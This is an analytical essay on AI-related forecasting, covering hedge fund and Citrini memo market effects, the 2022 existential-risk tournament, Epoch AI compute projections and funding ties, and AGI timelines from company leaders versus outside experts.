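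In a letter dated 24 July, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), he told the fund's clients it was "a particularly good time to add funds". The forced sale came within a week. He presumably meant it, since his own money was in the fund too, but new money from clients would have helped him whether or not he did.

He may not have to wait until the end of 2027 to profit from the forecast. Anthropic's early investors can't sell straight after the share offering, but IBTimes UK reports that up to 303 million shares could become eligible for sale on 15 December 2026. If those include some of the fund's shares, the fund could sell them a year before anyone can check the forecast.

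A smaller holding shows how much a letter like this can move a price. Singh reports in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* that at the end of September the fund held about $441 million of shares in SharonAI, which rents out computing power. After falls in October and early November, those shares would have been worth about $165 million. They rose by more than 50% after the letter recommending the company circulated. If the fund still held them all, it gained about $80 million on paper in a week, long before anyone could know whether the recommendation was good.

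To his credit, Aschenbrenner gave a date by which either he or the market would have "an extraordinary amount of egg on the face". He also put a 10% probability on a complete government shutdown of AI after a catastrophe, and thought AI shares could then fall by 80%. Few companies that forecast AI spending have given a probability for any bad outcome.

### A scenario that moved share prices

Citrini's memo is written as a report dated 30 June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies have replaced white-collar workers with AI, those workers spend less, and companies with falling sales save money by buying more AI. Software companies then default on their loans, and investors start to worry about the mortgages of well-paid professionals who have lost their jobs.

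The result depends on the assumption that this loop has "no natural brake". If laid-off workers found comparable jobs, if the owners of AI companies spent their gains, or if the government acted early, spending would fall less and the loop would slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with its own interest in markets, published a rebuttal within days.

Near the start of the memo, Citrini wrote, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." But the memo doesn't quite fit Spaniol and Rowland's definition of a scenario, because it tells only one story, without alternatives. That story is detailed, with real companies and invented Bloomberg headlines.

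Citrini published the memo on Sunday 22 February 2026. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by just over 1%. Three companies that appear in the memo fell further. American Express fell 7.2%, the delivery company DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to a CNN report quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026).

The memo was one of several causes of the fall in share prices. NDTV Profit also lists worries about tariffs and geopolitics, a new tool from Anthropic, and several weeks of earlier AI-related selling. But tariffs are unlikely to explain why a card company and a food-delivery app were hit in particular. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, observes that the hardest-hit companies seemed to have little in common except that the memo mentioned them. However, journalists reported the named companies that fell most, so a fair estimate of the memo's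 effect would have to compare all the companies it named with similar ones it left out.

Citrini had no bets against the companies named in the memo, according to NDTV Profit. If it had, the memo would look like the scheme that prosecutors accused Left of running. Van Geelen said that he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had expected shares to move, and that his firm was not positioned for a financial crisis. Its model portfolio included Nvidia and Alphabet. Those holdings fit the memo's scenario better than they might seem to, because in it Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue while the rest of the economy shrinks.

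The denial does not cover his co-author, Alap Shah, who runs an AI company and is chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, an investment firm. Financial Express describes these roles, but neither it nor NDTV Profit reports whether Lotus had positions in the companies that fell. Citrini also benefited apart from any trades, because it sells subscriptions and potential customers were calling by the end of Monday.

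People treated the scenario as a forecast despite its label. The next day, Invezz published *Citrini research* (2026) with a headline about the S&P 500 dropping 38% by June 2028. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, likens the scenario's reception to that of the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of Americans although the broadcasters occasionally reminded them that it was drama. Citrini's readers also had a reason to look for investment advice, because Citrini Research (2026) promises they will never have to ask "what's the trade?"

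Shah blurred the distinction himself when he predicted, the day after publication, that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5% within 18 months. By the memo's rule of thumb, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, so a 5% fall would cut it by 7.5% to 10%. Van Geelen was more careful, saying only that his team couldn't put the chance of something like this at zero, which is roughly what "plausible" means.

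The share prices suggest that investors took the label more seriously than headline writers did. If the scenario would cost the S&P 500 38% of its value, and the memo caused the whole 1% fall, investors acted as though it had raised the scenario's probability by about 3 percentage points. That is a reasonable response to a danger they hadn't considered, and far smaller than if they had treated the memo as a forecast. The reaction was stronger for the companies the memo named. If American Express would lose 60% of its value in the scenario, its fall beyond that of the market implies an increase of about 10 points. Some sellers may not have believed the story and only expected others to sell. The shares recovered along with the market on Tuesday. Nobody can tell how much further prices would have fallen without the label, because there was no second group of investors who read the same memo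 without it.

Prediction markets have since offered a way to estimate the scenario's probability. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains that people can bet on whether at least three of five conditions will come true before July 2028, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. People who hold their bets to the end profit only if they are right, but those who sell earlier can still profit by persuading someone else that the bet will win.

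## Compute forecasts by independent researchers

Forecasters who sell neither chips nor AI models are an imperfect standard for judging those who do. In 2022, a group of proven forecasters with no obvious stake in AI spending expected the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost less than a fifth of what Google is now thought to have spent on one. Epoch AI has done better, but it has to estimate quantities that only AI companies know, and in December 2026 Anthropic announced that outsiders had usually guessed too high.

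### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people who had consistently outperformed others at predicting world events. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and revised their forecasts over four stages. They had incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that helped others. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

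*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) reports that superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run of 2024 was $35 million, and that experts' median was $60 million. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) reports that both groups expected the largest run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2023 was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had forecast in 2020 that there would be a $1 billion run by 2025.

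The table compares the forecasts with later estimates of the largest known runs. The 2024 figure, from Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, is for Google's Gemini Ultra. The 2025 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, built by Elon Musk's xAI.

| Forecast | Amount | Largest known run by then | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35 million | $192 million | 5.5 times too low |
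| Experts, for 2024 | $60 million | $192 million | 3.2 times too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |

The superforecasters also expected spending to grow very slowly afterwards, doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate, $35 million in 2024 becomes about $300 million in 2050, a level that spending on Grok 4 passed 25 years early.

The experts' compute forecasts started closer to the truth than the superforecasters', but discussion made them worse. The experts started well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly, according to a reader's summary of the official results in the comments on Ajeya and Piper's post. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group moved the other much on existential risk, the tournament's main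 subject. The sample for the compute questions was small, with at most 21 experts, only five or six of them specialists in AI.

The teams' reasons were sensible for 2022. Published training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and recent research suggested that language models would run short of data before they got much bigger. One team wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than a model DeepMind had already published. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, at a cost Visual Capitalist puts at $79 million, and released it in March 2023. The superforecasters' typical 95th-percentile estimate for the end of 2024 was only $70 million. Unlike the forecasters, OpenAI's staff could have known that this was too low.

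Suppose an OpenAI executive had told the tournament that somebody would spend $192 million by the end of 2024. The forecast would have been exactly right, but it would have been 5.5 times the superforecasters' median, and many people would have called it hype from someone raising money. In the earlier notation, I/D is 5.5 and D/A is 0.18, so the whole gap between the two forecasts comes from the superforecasters' error. Bank analysts made the same kind of mistake about capital expenditure in 2024 and 2025. Reluctance to extrapolate fast growth is a simpler explanation for both errors than a shared interest, which is unlikely.

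The tournament's other questions show that disinterested people don't always guess low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had resolved. The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated climate technology. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The outcome was 0.01 million. The experts' forecast was 1.9 times the superforecasters', which was 32 times the outcome. If experts liked the technology because they worked on it, that might explain the 1.9-fold difference between the groups. The 32-fold error needs another explanation, which may partly be a hope that both groups shared, since most people would like carbon capture to work.

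### How Epoch AI projects training compute

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. Epoch AI also extends trends, but then checks whether the world could supply the money, chips and power those trends would require. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this method to project how many notable models will take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold matters because some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

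The first step is the size of the largest training run:

operations = money spent on the cluster × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training

Spending on the largest cluster had grown about threefold a year and training compute about 4.6-fold, so better chips and longer runs accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI then estimates the sizes of the year's other models relative to the largest, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024, and adjusts for how many developers it expects near the frontier. Finally, it samples models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

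Three scenarios vary the spending, the total number of models and the number near the frontier.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the first version, the training runs together needed an unreasonable amount of power by 2030 in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered the spending in both. Few forecasters with a stake in the outcome describe a check that made them cut their own numbers. Epoch AI also reports that its spending paths roughly match the average forecast of 13 of its staff. This is weaker support, because the staff work with the people who built the scenarios and read the same data.

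Another check uses a later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, which projects that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, while the computing power of all installed AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. The largest training runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity while they were under way. If runs don't get longer, that share would have to rise to about 39% by 2030 (2.5% × 1,000 ÷ 64). The remaining 61% would have to cover every competitor's training, all experiments and all paying customers. Longer runs would lower the share needed, but training compute could hardly keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030.

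### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has also argued that compute growth will slow sooner, because investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn and so prefer to scale up in steps, checking the returns before each one. Each step takes longer than the last. A lab can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five.

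Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Most of that delay comes from letting the waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. Adding one year per step would delay the trillion-dollar stock by less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years because each wait also delays the later steps. This reasoning holds if investors stop to look at returns at each step, but companies such as Anthropic have since made commitments that span several steps. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large, and that a government could shorten lead times by spending heavily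 up front.

So far, growth in the five largest cloud companies' capital expenditure hasn't slowed. This isn't a decisive test, because much of the money pays for sites that companies planned earlier, and the argument concerned a single lab's compute.

### Ten models above the threshold

Epoch AI's median projection was that about 10 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2026. The first to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Grok 4 followed at about 5 × 10²⁶. The leading labs usually keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside them can complete the count with confidence. The projection for 2026 is therefore unresolved and may remain so.

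If the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the trend behind the projection, it would have reached about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. Epoch AI's summary from around that time still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the cost of the most expensive run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, about the level Grok 4 had already reached. Either the largest runs stopped growing for a year or the companies stopped revealing them.

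Epoch AI had used the lead-time argument to predict nearly the opposite order of events. It expected growth in a lab's total stock of compute to slow first, while training runs kept growing fivefold for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock.

### Who pays Epoch AI

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, commissioned *AI in 2030*. The report discloses this on its first page and says the views are the authors' own. It concludes that compute growth will probably continue, and DeepMind gains if investors and governments expect that.

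But there is no sign that the commission raised the forecast, since Epoch AI had published nearly the same numbers earlier. The earlier report, on model counts, had training compute growing 4.6-fold a year and a $200 billion cluster in 2030, while the commissioned report has four- to fivefold growth and a cluster of about $200 billion. The commissioned report's figure of 1,000 times the compute equals about fourfold growth a year for five years, the bottom of its range.

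The commission may have affected the choice of question and the presentation. The earlier report gave three scenarios, whose largest clusters ranged from $30 billion to $1 trillion. The commissioned report mainly follows a single path in which current trends continue, and discusses why they might not. It also concentrates on what AI could do for scientific research, which it notes is an explicit goal of several leading developers. Neither choice makes any statement in the report false.

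Epoch AI's dealings with OpenAI were harder for readers to judge. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, a result unfavourable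 to OpenAI.

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so the episode isn't evidence that any compute forecast changed. Comparing the two reports could reveal a change only because Epoch AI had published a forecast before the commission and named the client afterwards. When funding is secret, readers don't know to make such a comparison.

Other funders may have different interests. The lead-time argument's lead author thanks the Long-Term Future Fund for supporting early research on the topic. The fund makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other dangers. This work predicted a slowdown, although a funder worried about AI might gain attention from forecasts of rapid growth.

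Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also name Epoch AI among the groups that should expand their tracking, although Epoch has taken money from two of the companies it tracks. Complete independence may be hard to find in this field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues themselves used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of their first draft.

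### Data that only the companies have

Refusing the companies' money would not end Epoch AI's dependence on them, because it also needs their data. To turn a model's training compute into dollars, Epoch AI uses this equation:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and outsiders usually have to guess it. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. At 60%, it costs $94 million. The number of operations is often a guess too, and an error in it changes the estimated cost in proportion.

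Forecasters get better data when companies have to disclose it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* relies on documents that two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Together with an earlier estimate for OpenAI, these provide three data points. It finds that most research compute goes to experiments and other work before the final run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise predicted that compute would shift from initial training towards experiments and synthetic data. A company can therefore use many data centres without training an enormous model.

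### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and many had used far fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point that day and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

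If this is right, 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 looks like too many, because one of the three leading developers supplied few of them in 2026. All three of Epoch AI's scenarios also assume that AI will not improve rapidly while leading models stay below 10²⁶ operations. In the conservative scenario, large training runs are rare because AI has disappointed. In the aggressive one, AI succeeds and runs get much larger. Epoch AI acknowledged in *AI in 2030* that capabilities could improve faster than it predicted if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck, but it did not write a scenario for that possibility.

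Cotra's 2020 forecast had a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that it underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Cotra forecast spending growth fairly accurately, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. Cotra said that algorithms were the part of the model that had received the least thought.

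The disclosure also makes the 2022 tournament's forecasts look slightly better. Some teams had argued that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth of models. At the H100 prices above, a run below 10²⁶ operations costs less than about $140 million, which is within the range the forecasters gave for 2030. They may have been roughly right about many leading models, but the question was about the largest run.

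Kaplan was taking part in a policy argument. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published data on how its models' pretraining had improved, asked other labs to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an industry-wide limit on how low the loss could go.

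Kaplan objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. The figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* support the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 and scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model. Kaplan preferred measures that include capability tests and auditors working inside the labs.

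Low compute figures help this case, since they suggest that regulators can't judge a model by the size of its training run. They also make Anthropic look efficient, a few weeks after it sold shares to the public. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. He also supported lowering one regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations. He expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. His support suggests that the company wasn't only trying to avoid regulation.

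The statement is probably true, but "most" and "fewer than 10²⁶" are too vague for Epoch AI to work out which of its estimates are wrong or by how much. Figures for each model would make that possible, especially if the auditors Kaplan proposes had checked them. For now, regulators have contradictory advice about the threshold. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would soon cover so many models that regulators might have to raise it, and Anthropic now argues that it covers too few.

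## Capability timelines from AI companies and from outsiders

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2030, while outside experts tend to give dates around 2050. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI, but a large disagreement remains when people answer nearly the same question. Company leaders may know things outsiders don't, may have gone into AI because they already believed in it, or may name early dates because early dates attract money.

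### The dates and what they refer to

In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. When reminded of this in Davos in January 2026, he said he didn't think he would be far off, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% that month, according to NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies*. By May he was giving 2029 or 2030 as the date, NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline* reports. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the latest dates from Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term.

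The outsiders' dates come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with superforecasters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Sarma and colleagues summarise that survey and the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers earn reputation points for accurate predictions.

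| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-laureate ability in many fields | 2026–27, or not long after |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February–August 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 or 2030 |
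| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | 2033 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

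The expert panel's date would be later than 2050 if it weren't conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional probability was 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between the two gives about 2057. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but by this estimate the experts' date is about 27 years later than Hassabis's.

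Definitions explain some of these differences. Metaculus has to settle its questions by concrete tests, which Sarma and colleagues think makes its target easier to reach than broader ideas of AGI. The expert panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Amodei's standard is also demanding, since few professionals at the 90th percentile could win a Nobel Prize, so the difference in definitions alone is unlikely to explain why his date is more than 20 years earlier than the panel's.

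The wording of a question can also affect forecasts more than it should. Researchers in the 2023 survey predicted full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so one would expect the dates to be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time companies need to put AI to work, but they also cite it as an example of how much framing affects answers.

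A fairer comparison uses two groups that answered nearly the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the people who entered a contest to forecast that year's progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median. The contestants answered later and had seen newer models, but the gap is mostly a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

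### Whether people inside the industry expect AGI sooner

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared how computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists answered the same questions. Differences between the groups were small, and only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The differences would probably be larger if working in AI gave people better information, or if the industry mainly attracted believers, because either would lead its staff to expect faster progress than other experts.

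This is evidence against a general industry bias, but only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry average could hide a real difference among those 20. The panel also can't show what their bosses privately believe.

A second survey found much the same. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The middle half of the economists gave this scenario a 7% to 20% chance, and the middle half of the AI experts, who came from companies and policy institutes, gave it a 5% to 20% chance. The groups differed more about economic growth. If progress was rapid, the median AI expert expected the US economy to grow 5.3% a year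 in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%.

Only 27 of these AI experts worked in the industry. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds and got 121 usable responses, and people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey may not be typical of their profession. Even so, the largest gap is between a few company leaders and almost everyone else, including many people in their own industry. Neither survey supports a simple contrast between optimistic insiders and sceptical outsiders.

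Selection could still explain that gap, because it can affect leaders more strongly than staff. An engineer may join an AI company for the salary, but somebody who starts one and raises billions probably believed in AI early. Journalists also quote the leaders who predict the earliest dates. Selection affects forecasters outside the companies too. The entrants to the contest that Epoch AI describes chose to spend their time predicting AI progress, and most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less.

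The average expert on the panel expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

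### Predictions that have come due

Company leaders have often predicted AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five well-known predictions by September and judged four of them wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, made while he worked at Google, that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

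These five predictions were chosen because they were prominent, so they aren't a fair sample, and marking them all as "missed" hides how close some came. In January 2026 Amodei said that engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and now edited what Claude wrote. His March 2025 prediction about AI writing code had a deadline of three to six months. It failed for the software industry, but about four months after the deadline it was true of at least some engineers at his own company. This suggests a simpler source of error than salesmanship. Leaders see AI at work in the companies that use it most, and may underestimate how long everyone else will take to adopt it.

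Two more deadlines are close. Musk's latest date for AGI is the end of this month. Amodei said in January that AI might do everything software engineers do within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in January 2027. Because he said "might" and gave no probability, he could defend the statement whatever happens.

Outsiders have made the opposite mistake. In April and May 2026, the expert panel forecast how AI would score by the end of the year on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. The best score was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median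 expert expected by December had already happened.

The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours on this measure by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that the length of the tasks AI can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours in early 2027.

The experts were also too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly. Little more than a year later, in November 2026, an Anthropic researcher proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Few of the experts can have expected this so soon, though an early success doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong. The proof also makes Amodei's prediction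 look better in mathematics, but he was predicting Nobel-level ability in many fields.

If company leaders have better information, outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs as the companies release new models, and they have. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Their answers in 2026 imply a chance of more than 40% for AGI by 2050, although the test for AGI was different. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its timelines.

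Outsiders' forecasts may partly follow AI companies' announcements. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and finds that nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. When so many forecasters change direction together, they are probably reacting to the same news, so their forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

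Inside information also has limited value for forecasting. Staff who have used an unreleased model may be several months ahead of the public, which could explain why they would have predicted METR's next score better than the panel did. But that head start can't explain a difference of more than 20 years, unless the unreleased model is already close to AGI or the staff know of a method that outsiders don't.

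### Older AI predictions

Expert predictions of AI were unreliable long before companies had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave dates. Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

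Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to benefit them. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and saw no sign that the dates clustered near the end of the forecasters' lives. They found better support for a tendency to predict AI about two decades away.

Their sample was small and predates modern language models, but outside experts still give similar intervals. In 2023 the researchers forecast 2047, and in 2026 the expert panel forecast 2050, both 24 years ahead. Company leaders now give much shorter intervals. Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years, and in January 2026 he was still promising AGI within a year. Amodei has so far kept his original date while Musk's has moved later, so Amodei's forecast is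 a better test of what he knows.

### Why people without a product may also forecast too early

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that the timing of rewards is enough to give Metaculus forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even if they aren't selling AI.

Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive within two years, and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance in the first year and another 20% in the second. The honest answer is 40%. If AGI arrives in the first year, the site can score the forecast at once, but it can score a "no" only after two years. A forecaster who cares more about this year's score than next year's therefore worries more about being too low than about being too high. With a penalty equal to the square of the error, the forecast that serves them best is

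G = (p + p₁r) / (1 + p₁r)

where p is the total probability, p₁ is the probability of an early "yes", and r is the extra weight they put on the earlier score. If they care 50% more about the earlier score, r is 0.5 and the best answer is (0.4 + 0.1) / 1.1, or about 45%. With no such preference, r is zero and the honest 40% is best.

Hoga and Lehmann tested whether people behave this way by comparing forecasts on two kinds of Metaculus question. Some questions had a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election. Others could resolve "yes" on any day before a deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. They compared each of 202 forecasters' answers to one kind of question with the same person's answers to the other, and weighted the forecasts so that both kinds covered a similar mix of topics.

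Events that happened 70% of the time received average forecasts of about 70% if the date was fixed, but 79% if the question could resolve early. For events that happened 30% of the time, the averages were 33% and 36%. When a question asked whether something would *not* happen, so that only a "no" could come early, the forecasts tended to be too low. Impatience for a score would produce both errors. Some other habit of thought, such as general excitement about dramatic events, might produce the overestimates but would not obviously produce both errors.

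The study implies that the Metaculus date for AGI is probably somewhat too early, but can't show by how much. Half of the forecasts in its data were made for no more than 118 days ahead, and only 2% to 3% concerned AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over longer periods, because forecasters have to wait longer for a question to resolve as "no".

The same incentive exists without a scoring system. A commentator who predicts AGI by 2027 could be famous that year, while one who predicts that it won't come before 2050 must wait 24 years for full credit. Independent researchers and campaigners therefore have a reason to name early dates, and so does a chief executive, even if the forecast doesn't affect the company's share price.

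### Money and warnings of danger

AI companies have a commercial motive to predict that AGI will arrive soon. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 may accept large losses in 2026 that one who expects it in 2050 probably wouldn't. If this motive drives the forecasts, leaders who depend on outside investors should predict earlier dates than leaders whose companies can pay for AI from existing profits.

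The comparison gives mixed results. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all raised money for their AI companies and given earlier dates than Hassabis, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising. But Suleyman works for Microsoft, which is just as able to fund itself, and his date is among the earliest, though for a milestone that may be easier to reach. Five people are too few to establish whether raising money leads to earlier forecasts, especially when they define AGI differently.

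Company leaders also warn that AI could be disastrous, which seems to conflict with their interest in selling it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023. His concerns include AI acting against human interests, bioterrorism, mass unemployment and surveillance by authoritarian governments, according to NDTV. Hassabis said in Davos that a slightly slower pace would be good.

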